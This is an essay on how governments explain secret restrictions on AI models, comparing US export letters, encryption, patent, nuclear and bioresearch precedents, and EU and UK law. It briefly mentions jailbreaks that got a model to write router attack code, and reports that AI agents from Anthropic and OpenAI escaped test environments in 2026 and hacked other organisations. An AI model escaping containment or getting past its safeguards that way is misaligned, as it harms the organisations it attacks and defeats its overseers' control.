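A lawsuit also need not end cooperation. Lin noted in August that the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas while fighting the company in court. Suing the Commerce Department is riskier, because it can decide whether a developer may offer its next model to foreign customers. Anthropic did not join Legion's suit and had thanked the administration for working with it on a solution, according to 商傳媒's *美政府限Anthropic AI模型外國存取 法務科技商提告爭權益* (2026).

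The settlement restored Anthropic's sales, but no court decided whether remote use of a model is an export, whether the department can impose an interim control by private letter, or whether Anthropic was entitled to the evidence. No independent reviewer decided whether the finding was right. If the department reimposes the restriction, Anthropic will have no ruling to rely on, and the government will cite Anthropic's commitments as a sign that the company accepted the department's authority.

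The government can answer that the power exists so that officials can act with speed and discretion. The export lawyer Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the case for a conservative approach in which officials "stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later". A dangerous method can spread in hours, and a judge who suspended a restriction by mistake could not recall attack code that foreign users had already obtained. Congress also chose to exempt export controls from ordinary review. Anthropic got its models back sooner than it probably would have through a court.

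Urgency is a reason to delay an explanation, but not to withhold it forever. In the Fable 5 case, the two sides discussed the technical merits in private, and nobody ruled on them afterwards.

Discretion is harder for a developer to argue against. Officials might reasonably treat two models with the same jailbreak differently because one company screens its customers more carefully, or because they have confidential doubts about the other company's security. If officials had to give written reasons, every developer could compare its case with the last one and demand the same treatment. Developers would consider equal treatment fair, but officials might respond by restricting both models.

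## Earlier cases from encryption, patents, nuclear information and virology

American officials had to choose between secrecy and explanation long before they restricted an AI model. They withheld the reasons for a cipher's design, ordered inventors not to discuss their inventions, sued a magazine over an article on the hydrogen bomb, and received advice to keep details out of two papers on bird flu. The drug regulator, by contrast, must give written reasons whenever it stops a clinical trial.

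| Case | What the secrecy or restriction covered | What the affected party learned | What officials withheld | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Encryption Standard, 1970s | The reasons for a cipher's design | IBM knew the reasons, but users did not | The attack that the design resisted | Outsiders rediscovered the attack, and an IBM designer explained it in 1994 |
| Patent secrecy orders, since 1951 | Patent applications | The type of order and a general concern | The agency's detailed reasons | Agencies renew most orders every year |
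| *The Progressive*, 1979 | A magazine article | The legal basis, the concern and an offer to help rewrite | Secret affidavits | The government gave up after a newspaper published similar material |
| H5N1 papers, 2011–2012 | Details in two scientific papers | Reasons, and a chance to revise | A classified briefing | The advisory board changed its advice |
| Clinical holds | Drug trials | Specific reasons and what to correct | Usually little | The regulator lifts the hold once the company has answered its concerns |

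### The Data Encryption Standard

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) scrambles data so that only someone with the secret key can read it. IBM developed it around 1974, after a banking customer asked for a way to protect messages from cash machines. The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, adopted it as a national standard in 1977 and published the whole algorithm, but not the reasons for its design.

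The National Security Agency had advised IBM on the cipher, and many people suspected that it had planted a "trap door", a hidden weakness that only the agency could use. They worried most about the S-boxes, eight tables of numbers at the centre of the cipher. An old encyclopedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library says the agency strengthened the S-boxes but pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. The two sides settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so the final version had 1/256 as many possible keys as the 64-bit one.

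Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained the choice twenty years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). The IBM team had built the S-boxes to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack it had known about since at least 1974. Researchers outside the government and IBM did not publish the attack until around 1990.

In this attack, the attacker gets a machine that holds the secret key to encrypt two messages that differ in a known way, then follows the difference between them. DES mixes each piece of a message with part of the key by an operation called exclusive-or, written ⊕. If *a* and *b* are matching pieces of the two messages and *k* is the part of the key, the key cancels out:

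(*a* ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*b* ⊕ *k*) = *a* ⊕ *b*

The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters an S-box without knowing the key. If that difference usually produced one particular output difference, the attacker could predict its path through the cipher's sixteen rounds and work back to the key. IBM required that, of the 32 input pairs with any given difference, no more than 8 produce the same output difference. The attacker's prediction is therefore correct for one S-box with a probability of at most 1/4, and for *n* of them with a probability of at most (1/4)^*n*, if the S-boxes behave independently. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later published an attack on DES that needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, which Coppersmith considered infeasible.

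The agency had a sound reason for secrecy. Anyone who read the rule about pairs of inputs could have worked out the attack it was meant to block, which was powerful against many other ciphers. Secrecy did not stop IBM from building a strong product, because its designers knew the attack. But the banks and other users got no explanation.

Coppersmith had helped design DES and acknowledged his strong opinions about it, but outsiders' work supports his account of the S-boxes, which resist the attack much better than random tables would. The suspicion about the key was better founded. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days by trying keys one after another. The agency's advice had apparently made the cipher stronger in one way and weaker in another, and outsiders could not tell which was which. The reassuring answer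 about the S-boxes also did not make later secrecy safe to trust. In 2014 NIST withdrew a random-number generator that the agency had promoted, after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that it contained a back door.

The comparison with Fable 5 is loose, because the government was promoting DES and IBM lost no sales by staying silent. DES would be more like a case in which officials privately told Larkfield how to repair Tern and asked it not to tell customers why. Larkfield would have the information it needed, but its customers might reasonably wonder whether the change served them or an intelligence agency.

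### Published limits on key length

Officials later regulated encryption in a way that companies could predict. Until 1996, American export rules treated most strong encryption as a weapon. In the early 1990s, companies could fairly easily export software with 40-bit keys, and from the end of 1998, they could export most 56-bit products after one technical review. The Commerce Department relaxed the rules much further in 2000, but its control list still uses 56 bits as a dividing line for ordinary encryption.

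The government never fully explained why it chose those numbers, but an engineer could check a key's length before the company sold anything. De Mooy, who wants officials to publish their standard for reviewing AI models, cites these limits as a precedent and calls for a "bit-length equivalent" for AI.

A published limit has drawbacks. Foreign governments could guess from the 40-bit rule that American codebreakers could handle keys of that length. Companies also made weaker products for foreign customers, and in 1997 a graduate student broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. Some websites still supported the old export versions in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could exploit them.

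The bigger difficulty for AI is that engineers have to test a model to discover its abilities, whereas they choose the length of an encryption key. They can count the computing operations used in training, and De Mooy notes that an earlier American threshold was 10^26, while the EU's is 10^25. But she regards such a number only as a first screen, since more efficient methods, or extra training that takes little computing power, can make a model more capable without pushing it over the threshold. A threshold also does little to explain a jailbreak. Anthropic could have learned from one that Fable 5 would face a review, but not that asking the model to fix code would get past its safeguards.

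### Secrecy orders on patents

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the government can forbid inventors from disclosing their work. The patent office shows defence agencies any applications that might affect national security. If the head of an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2025). While the order lasts, the office does not publish the application or grant a patent.

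The inventor learns which of three types of order applies, and therefore whom they may still tell. The first covers export-controlled technical data and lets the inventor share it within the export rules and seek patents in certain countries. The second covers classified information, which the inventor must handle much as a defence contractor would. The third forbids nearly all disclosure without permission. The Act does not require the agency to explain what harm it foresees. Agencies screen applications against a list of sensitive technologies, and the most recent public version dates from 1971.

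In fiscal 2024, the latest year with official figures, agencies imposed 356 new secrecy orders, up from 125 the year before and 45 in fiscal 2020, according to the patent office data in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The Navy sponsored 168 of the new orders and the Air Force 113. Of the 356, 145 concerned export-controlled data and 102 were of the strictest kind. At the end of the year, 6,471 orders were in effect. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a later total of 6,543, but it is a much weaker source than the patent office's table.

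In peacetime an order lasts for one year, and the patent office can renew it only if the agency determines again that the national interest requires it. Agencies rescinded 40 orders in fiscal 2024, fewer than one for every 150 in effect when the year began. These figures don't show whether the renewal requirement is a real check, because they would look the same whether nearly all the inventions were still sensitive or officials renewed the orders without much thought.

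Officials use the term "John Doe" orders for those imposed on private inventors who worked without government money. The Federation of American Scientists describes these orders as constitutionally suspect because they restrain the speech of private people. An inventor can ask the patent office to rescind an order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but will find it hard to argue against an unstated reason. Publicity has sometimes worked faster than these formal steps. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order covering an encryption device, and the government withdrew it within about two months after his university protested.

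The Act also lets inventors claim compensation for the damage an order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. But inventors can claim only after the patent office confirms that it would otherwise have granted the patent, and they must then prove how much the invention would have earned if it had not been kept secret. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the patent office had no record of a patent on any invention it released from secrecy in 2018. By the time an order ends, years or decades later, the invention may have little commercial value.

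An inventor under a secrecy order already knows everything about the invention, and the order stops that knowledge from spreading. Larkfield, by contrast, might not know the trick that led officials to restrict Tern. Compensation could still work for AI, because the government can pay for a loss without revealing why it imposed the restriction. The export rules that the department used against Anthropic contain no similar provision for compensation.

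### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly magazine, sent the Energy Department an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the facts. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance. He had spent six months piecing the design together from published material, visits to weapons plants and interviews.

The department did not have to show that it owned or controlled this information, although officials must do so when they classify something under the President's order. The Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the design of nuclear weapons, no matter who worked it out, until the government declassifies it. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

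In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the federal judge Robert Warren (1979) recounted that the department's general counsel telephoned the editors two days after the article arrived. The next day Duane Sewell, an assistant secretary, told them that only some passages were secret and offered to help rewrite them so that the magazine could publish. The editors had been told the legal basis, the government's stated concern and a possible way to publish before the government restricted them. They refused the offer, and the government sued on March 8.

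Warren stopped publication the next day and issued a longer-lasting injunction on March 26. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb also requires a large industry and skilled scientists, but he thought it could save a medium-sized country from wasting time on designs that would not work. He also reasoned that if he wrongly silenced the magazine, someone could correct the error later, but nobody could undo a nuclear war. Government lawyers could make a similar argument about a dangerous model, though they would need evidence that the harm was anywhere near as large.

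The most important affidavits were secret. The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances and attended the closed hearing, but could not tell their clients what they learned there. Morland and the editors declined clearances because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could publish. They therefore had to decide how to fight the case without seeing much of the evidence.

The defence found an expert in Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. He had the knowledge and clearance to assess the government's technical arguments, and he disputed them. Larkfield would similarly need an expert who understands how classifiers fail, has a clearance and is free to contradict the government.

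Warren refused to appoint his own experts because he thought they would only add more opinions. Instead, he proposed a panel of two weapons scientists, two people from the media and a senior lawyer, all with clearances. The panel would discuss the disputed passages with both sides and report within ten days. He said he would issue the injunction if either side refused, and he issued it that day.

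The secret came out anyway. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found two weapons reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, where they had been for years because the government had declassified them by mistake. In June, Warren ruled that the mistake did not put the reports in the public domain, although he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them. Physicists at the Argonne laboratory complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn that the government's own statements in court had in effect confirmed Morland's design. The Energy Department classified the letter, but seven newspapers published it (Parker 2009, *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*).

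In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, explaining what he had worked out about the hydrogen bomb. The Justice Department dropped its case the next day. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reports that the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, put its legal costs by then at $150,000. The appeals court vacated the injunction without deciding whether Warren had been right to issue it, and the article appeared in the November issue.

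*The Progressive* had stronger legal protection than an AI developer restricted under export law. Judges presume that an order stopping publication is unconstitutional, and the government had to persuade a judge before it could restrict the magazine. Anthropic had to comply with the June 12 letter before any court review. The government's accidental confirmation of the design is a closer parallel. When officials announce a restriction on Tern, attackers learn that it has a weakness worth looking for, even if the officials never describe the jailbreak.

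### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two research teams changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded both. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) reviewed them before publication.

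That December, the board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out details that would let someone recreate the viruses. It explained that the work showed H5N1 could become a pandemic threat, which public health officials needed to know, but that the exact mutations could help an attacker. The researchers therefore knew the board's concern and which parts of their papers caused it.

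They used this information to reply at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012, where they presented unpublished data and clarified their results, and then to rewrite both papers. CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal* recounts that Fouchier's new version made clear that the airborne viruses had not killed the ferrets. Readers of the first version could easily have thought otherwise.

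The board met again in late March. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), members read the revised papers, questioned the authors, considered new unpublished data on the virus in nature and received a classified security briefing. They then voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper, and 12 to 6 for publication of Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further clarification.

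The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air. It also concluded that the data could help countries watch for dangerous strains and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's modified viruses appeared to be as harmful as the original strain, so his paper could directly help someone misuse the work. A fuller explanation had changed some minds, but experts who saw the same evidence still disagreed about the danger.

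The board received the authors' replies at the same time as the other new information, so it is hard to tell how much the replies mattered. The published findings do not disclose what the classified briefing contained or whether it supported publication. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright, a critic of the research, saw the reversal as practical. He said in Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that much of the information was already public, that the rest would probably leak, and that "information that's not born classified can't be reborn as classified."

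The Dutch government also insisted that Fouchier obtain an export licence before sending his manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received it in April 2012. A Dutch court later upheld the requirement, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015. It did not decide whether export law should cover such a paper, because the researchers had already published and it saw no live dispute.

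The board could only advise, and nobody had switched off a product while its members deliberated. The researchers also understood their experiments better than the board did, whereas the government's laboratory may know more about a jailbreak than the developer does. Nobody can withdraw a mutation once it has been published, so the papers are a better comparison for the release of a model's weights than for Fable 5, which Anthropic could switch off and repair.

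### How the drug regulator stops a trial

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a company from testing a new drug on people by imposing a clinical hold. Common reasons are an unreasonable risk to patients, unqualified researchers or too little information to judge the risk. The FDA can impose a hold by telephone on the same day, as quickly as the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic.

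The FDA's regulations require officials to try to resolve the problem with the company before imposing a clinical hold, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. When the FDA imposes a hold, it must identify the affected trials and briefly explain why, then provide a full written explanation as soon as possible and within 30 days. Section 505(i) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also requires the agency to specify the information it relied on. An equivalent rule for AI restrictions would give the developer the finding and at least a description of the evidence.

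The company can then correct the problems and send a complete response. The FDA must answer in writing within 30 days and give reasons if it keeps the hold. The trial cannot restart just because that deadline passes, so a late answer does not put patients at risk. A company that disagrees with the reasons can ask more senior officials to reconsider.

If the same deadline had applied to Fable 5, the Commerce Department would have had until July 12 to send its full explanation, twelve days after it lifted the restriction. Anthropic would have benefited more from the rules on talking first and giving a brief explanation at once.

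The FDA can explain its decisions more easily because most of its evidence comes from the company's own studies, and it seldom has an informant to protect. The closest it comes is when a competitor's confidential trial shows that a whole class of drugs may be dangerous. The agency must then warn one company without revealing the other's trade secrets. This is similar to the problem of describing Amazon's report to Anthropic, but much simpler than concealing an intercepted call.

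### Which lessons recur

Technical secrets became harder to keep once capable people started looking for them. Biham and Shamir published the attack on DES about sixteen years after IBM knew of it, Hansen's letter appeared six months after the government sued *The Progressive*, and Ebright thought much of the bird flu data was already public. Officials who withhold a jailbreak from a developer can probably keep it secret only for a while, and they need to ask whether an attacker or the developer will make better use of that time.

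Officials also repeatedly told the affected party more than they told the public. IBM's designers, the magazine's cleared lawyers and companies under clinical holds all knew more than outsiders did. So officials shared details privately even when publishing them would have been dangerous, although a private disclosure can achieve little if the recipient is not allowed to pass it on, as happened with the magazine's lawyers.

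Other lessons rest on a single case. Only the encryption rules show that a published threshold can work alongside secret methods, and that threshold measured something much easier to count than a model's abilities. Only the patent system pays people for obeying a secret order. Only in *The Progressive* did a cleared technical expert answer the government's scientists, and he did not win the case. Only in the bird flu dispute did advisers change their minds after hearing from the people affected, and other evidence may have helped to persuade them. Clinical holds show that officials can act first and explain by a deadline, but not that they could do so while protecting a spy.

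None of these cases settles whether officials must give a developer a secret it does not already have. IBM, the inventors, Morland and the virologists all held the sensitive knowledge, and the government wanted to stop it from spreading. A developer may not have such knowledge, so the rulings for Ralls and Hesai are closer precedents on this point, because both companies sought evidence that only the government had.

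## How EU and UK law treat secret reasons

American courts usually let the government withhold classified evidence from a company, and they have not settled whether it must always provide a summary. The EU's highest court has ruled that an authority must disclose at least the essence of its reasons, even when the evidence is secret. Britain allows closed hearings, in which a security-cleared lawyer argues for the party who cannot see the evidence. Courts developed both approaches largely in cases about suspected terrorists, so it is less certain how much they would help an AI developer.

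### What the European Commission must tell a developer

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, fine the developer and have the model withdrawn from the market.

| Step | What the developer receives | Time to respond |
|---|---|---|
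| Request for information | Legal basis, purpose and the information wanted | The Commission sets a deadline |
| Access for testing | Legal basis, purpose, reasons and the kind of access wanted | The Commission sets a deadline |
| Restriction | The exact grounds and how to challenge them | At least 10 working days before the restriction |
| Urgent restriction | The exact grounds and how to challenge them | As soon as possible afterwards |
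| Fine | Preliminary findings and access to the file | At least 21 days |

*Article 92* requires officials to give reasons when they ask to test a model. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, lets them ask for the weights and for any access that the developer's own employees have. They can also require the developer to switch off logs that would record what they do. This keeps the test questions secret but leaves the developer with no record of its own. If the testers made a mistake with Larkfield's model, Tern, the company could discover it only from what the testers chose or had to disclose.

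Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer ignores the request, *Article 101* allows a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can also offer commitments to reduce a risk, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action.

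The developer's basic rights come from an older product-safety law, which *Article 94*, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition, extends to general-purpose models. Article 18 of that law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), requires an authority to state "the exact grounds" of a measure, send them to the company without delay, and explain how and by when it can challenge the measure. The Commerce Department's June 12 letter to Anthropic would probably not have met this requirement, since it named little beyond the risk in the export rule. But no court has decided how exact the grounds must be for an AI model.

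The authority must normally give the company at least 10 working days to respond before acting. In an urgent case, the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. The July rules also let the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the AI Act. The Commission could therefore act against Tern as quickly as the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5. In an urgent case, it would not have to hear Larkfield first, but it would still have to state its grounds.

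### Access to the file

A developer facing a fine has more rights. The Commission must send it preliminary findings, and it can reply in up to 50 pages. It can also ask for the documents that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole unredacted file, but they may not tell the developer what they learn. An outside expert could therefore notice that the Commission had tested the wrong version of Tern and tell officials. These advisers have a week to ask for particular documents in a form the developer can see.

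The rules work best when the secret belongs to another company. They exclude from disclosure confidential information, correspondence and internal documents of the Commission and national authorities, so even the outside experts would probably not see a tip from an intelligence service. Article 78 of the Act also requires officials to protect classified information and national security interests. The Commission may disclose protected material when necessary to prove an infringement, but the rule does not require it to.

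These detailed rights also apply only when the Commission is considering a fine. If the Commission restricts Tern without proposing one, Larkfield can demand the exact grounds and cite the general right to see one's own file, which is in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but it cannot rely on the July rules to send an expert to read the evidence.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, left these articles unchanged. It added separate rules for most products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. The AI Office must explain which measures it is considering or what the developer should do before it finds that such a product breaks the Act.

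Officials may never reach these formal steps. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice". These talks can be quick and frank, but the AI Act sets no minimum for what officials must disclose in them.

The Act also leaves national security largely to the member states. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* says that the Act does not affect their national-security powers or apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national-security purposes. Tern is a commercial product, so the exclusion for those systems would not cover it. But if France restricted Tern because of an intercepted call, it would probably act under French law, and Larkfield could not use the Act to demand the exact grounds. However, a government can't always avoid EU law by invoking national security.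 Verfassungsblog recounts that member states have long tried to keep sole control over national security, and that the EU's highest court has responded with numerous conditions.

### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The Commission is now considering whether to use its new powers against two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. In summer 2026, AI agents from both companies got out of test environments and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In October, the Commission sent both developers requests for information about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

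*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

At this stage, neither developer has a right to see the Commission's file. *Article 91* requires the Commission to state the legal basis and purpose of a request, but not the evidence behind it. The companies need the file less than Larkfield would, because they disclosed the incidents themselves and probably know more about them than the Commission does. But they may not know which of their duties officials think they broke.

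Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers both sets of incidents. The Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

### What the EU courts require

The leading ruling on secret reasons came from a British case, while Britain was still in the EU. In 2006 British officials refused to readmit a man known in court as ZZ, a French and Algerian citizen who had lived in Britain for years. They said he threatened public security but told him very little about why. A British court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how much he was entitled to know.

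In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the person must always learn the essence of the grounds, because otherwise the right to be heard would mean nothing. The Court disagreed with one of its advisers, Advocate General Yves Bot, who, as de Boer recounts, thought that a government could withhold even the essence of its reasons in highly exceptional circumstances.

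The Open Society Justice Initiative's *Case Watch* explains that a national court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence. The government must prove that disclosure would harm security. If it does, the court can let it withhold evidence and some of its grounds, but not the essence of those grounds. ZZ's case was about entering a country, but a commentary in Judging the Charter argues that the ruling should apply widely, because the Court based it on the Charter's general right to a fair hearing.

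Under this ruling, a government could keep an intercepted call about Tern secret but would have to tell Larkfield the main point of what it believed. If Larkfield were told that "foreign officers are using Tern to attack routers", that might be enough for it to argue that the restriction was disproportionate, even if its engineers could do little with the information.

Six weeks after ZZ, the Court decided a case in which an authority had not shown its evidence even to the judges. In 2001 the EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman listed by the United Nations as an associate of al-Qaeda. He had received a summary of the allegations, but the EU authorities produced no evidence to support them. The Court ruled for Kadi in a judgment known as Kadi II. The EU could not restrict him without evidence of his involvement in terrorism, according to the Court's press release,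 *The Court dismisses the appeals against the General Court’s ‘Kadi II’ judgment* (2013).

According to European Sanctions' *The ECJ's judgment in Kadi II* (2013), the Court held that security can never justify hiding evidence from the judges. If there is a good reason to hide it from the affected person, the judges must look for a compromise, such as a summary, and consider whether secrecy makes the evidence less convincing. If the authority won't give the judges the evidence, a passage quoted by Courthouse News requires them to decide "solely on the material which has been disclosed to them".

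Later that year the Court applied this approach to a company, the Iranian firm Fulmen. The EU had frozen Fulmen's assets because it had allegedly installed equipment at a secret nuclear site. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, said that its evidence came from confidential sources and did not give the judges even a summary, and the Court ruled for Fulmen.

It makes sense to give less weight to evidence that the other side could not check, but judges may then have to lift a justified restriction because an agency will not expose its source. The protection can also come very late. Kadi waited almost twelve years for the final judgment, and the United Nations had removed him from its list by then.

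### Closed hearings in Britain

When ZZ's case returned to London, the Court of Appeal applied the EU ruling. WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014) summarises the court's conclusion that the need to protect confidential evidence could not justify withholding the essence of the grounds. Britain has since left the EU, and the Charter is no longer part of its law. So a British company must rely mainly on British law and the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty that Britain still follows.

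Parliament created special advocates in 1997 for immigration cases involving secret evidence. The Justice and Security Act 2013 allowed closed hearings in civil cases more generally. The affected party and its own lawyers must leave these hearings, while the judge, the government's lawyers and the special advocate stay. The special advocate can press for more disclosure, question witnesses and argue that the evidence is weak.

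A special advocate can talk freely with the party before reading the secret material. Afterwards, the party can still send the advocate written information, but the advocate needs the court's permission to discuss the case with the party. The government learns of any request for permission and can object.

The duty to give a gist comes from Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3), which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 2009. AF was under a control order, which let ministers impose restrictions such as a curfew on terrorism suspects without a conviction. The judges followed a European Court of Human Rights ruling from earlier that year and held that AF had to know enough about the allegations to give the special advocate effective instructions. The government could keep its sources and the details of its evidence secret. But if it disclosed only general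 assertions and relied decisively on secret material, the hearing would be unfair, however strong that material was. The government dropped AF's control order instead of disclosing more.

Larkfield could give its special advocate useful instructions about Tern if it knew that the concern was attack code for routers. Its engineers could explain how Tern and rival models handle such requests. A bare reference to foreign military intelligence would not be enough.

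The duty does not apply in every case. In Home Office v Tariq (2011), an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance sued for discrimination. The Supreme Court held that he was not automatically entitled to a gist, because his liberty was not at stake. The 2013 Act requires a judge who allows secrecy to consider ordering a summary, but the summary must not contain anything that would damage national security. A developer that had lost only sales would therefore have to argue that a fair trial required more disclosure.

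A company can win that argument, as the Iranian bank Bank Mellat did. In 2009 the Treasury barred British financial firms from dealing with the bank because of its alleged links to Iran's nuclear programme. The Court of Appeal held that the bank was entitled to the kind of disclosure that AF had received. In 2013 the Supreme Court set aside the Treasury's order, holding that the bank should have had a chance to respond before the order was made and that singling it out was not justified when other Iranian banks posed similar risks. Anthropic made a similar complaint when it argued that other models could do what Fable 5 had done. The justices read a secret lower-court judgment in a closed session, but it did not affect their decision.

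### Arguments about special advocates

Some special advocates are among the strongest critics of their own role. In 2011, when the government proposed to expand closed hearings, 57 of them replied that such hearings were "inherently unfair". Their main complaint was that, after reading the evidence, they could not ask the excluded party about it without the court's permission. They rarely applied for permission, partly because the application could reveal their thinking to the government. They also had little practical ability to call their own expert witnesses.

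Both problems would be serious in a case about an AI model, because a barrister could easily miss a technical mistake in the evidence. Larkfield could reduce the risk by briefing its special advocate beforehand on Tern's versions, safeguards and common testing errors, but the briefing could not cover questions that nobody had thought to ask.

Defenders of special advocates reply that the practical alternatives, such as excluding the evidence or letting a judge read it with nobody to argue against it, can be worse. In 2004 Lord Woolf, then England's most senior judge, upheld a decision to free a detainee known as M and cited the case as evidence that special advocates could help detainees obtain justice.

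In 2006 a special advocate noticed that the government had given conflicting secret accounts of the same false passport in two cases. No excluded party could have discovered this. But the advocate noticed only because they had worked on both cases, so a similar mistake could easily go unnoticed when each case has a different advocate.

Some critics object that a special advocate makes an unfair hearing look fair, since the losing party might still not know why it lost. That objection is stronger when someone faces detention than when a company loses sales. But in an AI case, a special advocate, like a cleared engineer, would be unable to tell the people who could repair Tern what was wrong with it.

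### Reasons for orders about investments

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block or undo a deal in which someone gains control of a sensitive company or asset, and assets include source code and trade secrets. This is narrower than the Commission's power under the AI Act to have a general-purpose model withdrawn, which has no British equivalent. In July 2022, for example, ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. They might also stop Larkfield from licensing Tern's weights to a foreign buyer.

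Before making a final order, ministers must consider what the companies involved have told them. They must then publish a summary of the order and their reasons, but can omit anything whose publication would harm national security or someone's commercial interests. A company normally has 28 days to ask a court to review the decision, which is a short time to prepare a case when it may not fully know the reasons.

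In December 2022 ministers ordered LetterOne, an investment company whose founders included Russian businessmen under sanctions, to sell the British broadband company Upp. Ministers published reasons that referred to LetterOne's ultimate owners and Upp's broadband network but did not set out the evidence of a threat. LetterOne challenged the fairness of the process and the order itself. The High Court rejected the challenge in November 2024, giving ministers considerable room to judge the risk. A developer in the same position would struggle to win by arguing that ministers had overestimated the danger.

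### One secret case in three systems

Suppose nobody in government has tested Tern. Officials have only the intercepted call about the maintenance-log trick and a report from a source who says the trick works, and both are secret. In the United States, officials send Larkfield an export letter. In the EU, the Commission temporarily bars Tern from the market. In Britain, ministers stop Larkfield from licensing Tern's weights to a foreign buyer. Larkfield goes to court in all three places.

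| | United States | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Larkfield should learn | The restriction and its legal basis, but perhaps none of the evidence | At least the essence of the grounds | The published reasons, and a gist if a fair trial requires one |
| Who examines the secret evidence | A judge | Judges | A judge and a special advocate |
| If officials refuse any summary | The judge may still be able to rely on the evidence | The judges may give it less weight, or none if they cannot see it | Larkfield may still lose, unless it is entitled to a gist |

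Under the Ralls rule, American officials would not have to show Larkfield the call or the source's report. The EU rule would help Larkfield more, but it would also put the source in more danger, because so few officers know the method. The judges might accept a summary saying that disguised requests can get router attack code from Tern. If the Commission refused to disclose even that, it would probably lose.

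An intelligence service that foresaw this problem might withhold the call from the Commission. It could instead ask a national government to act under that country's security law, or quietly telephone Larkfield, which would then have no right to an explanation.

In Britain, a special advocate could point out that the officers might be wrong and that nobody had tried the method. The advocate could argue this without an engineer's help or any contact with Larkfield. An American or EU judge reading the call might also think of it, but Larkfield's lawyers would not know to raise it. A British judge who agreed could tell officials to test Tern or justify the order without that claim, but might still decide that ministers were entitled to act before they were certain.

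## Writing a disclosure duty for AI restrictions

The EU's AI Act requires officials to state their exact grounds when they restrict a model. No American statute requires this for AI models. Since June 2026, policy researchers, Anthropic and members of Congress have proposed changes. Most accept that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model quickly, but they disagree on how much it should have to explain and how soon.

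### Proposals from outside Congress

The policy consultant Michelle De Mooy would give developers the most protection. She wants officials to explain in writing their evidence, their reasoning and the standard they applied, with only narrow redactions for national security. They would also have to say how the restriction could be lifted and let the developer appeal to a different authority. Reviews before release would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model unless officials named a legal power to keep restricting it and gave their reasons.

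De Mooy calls these the minimum rights that companies already have in other regulated fields, including export control. That is roughly true when the Commerce Department denies a licence, but not when it sends an is-informed letter. She would also require officials who fail to report on their reviews to notify an inspector general or Congress. If the failures continued, the framework would expire or need renewal by Congress.

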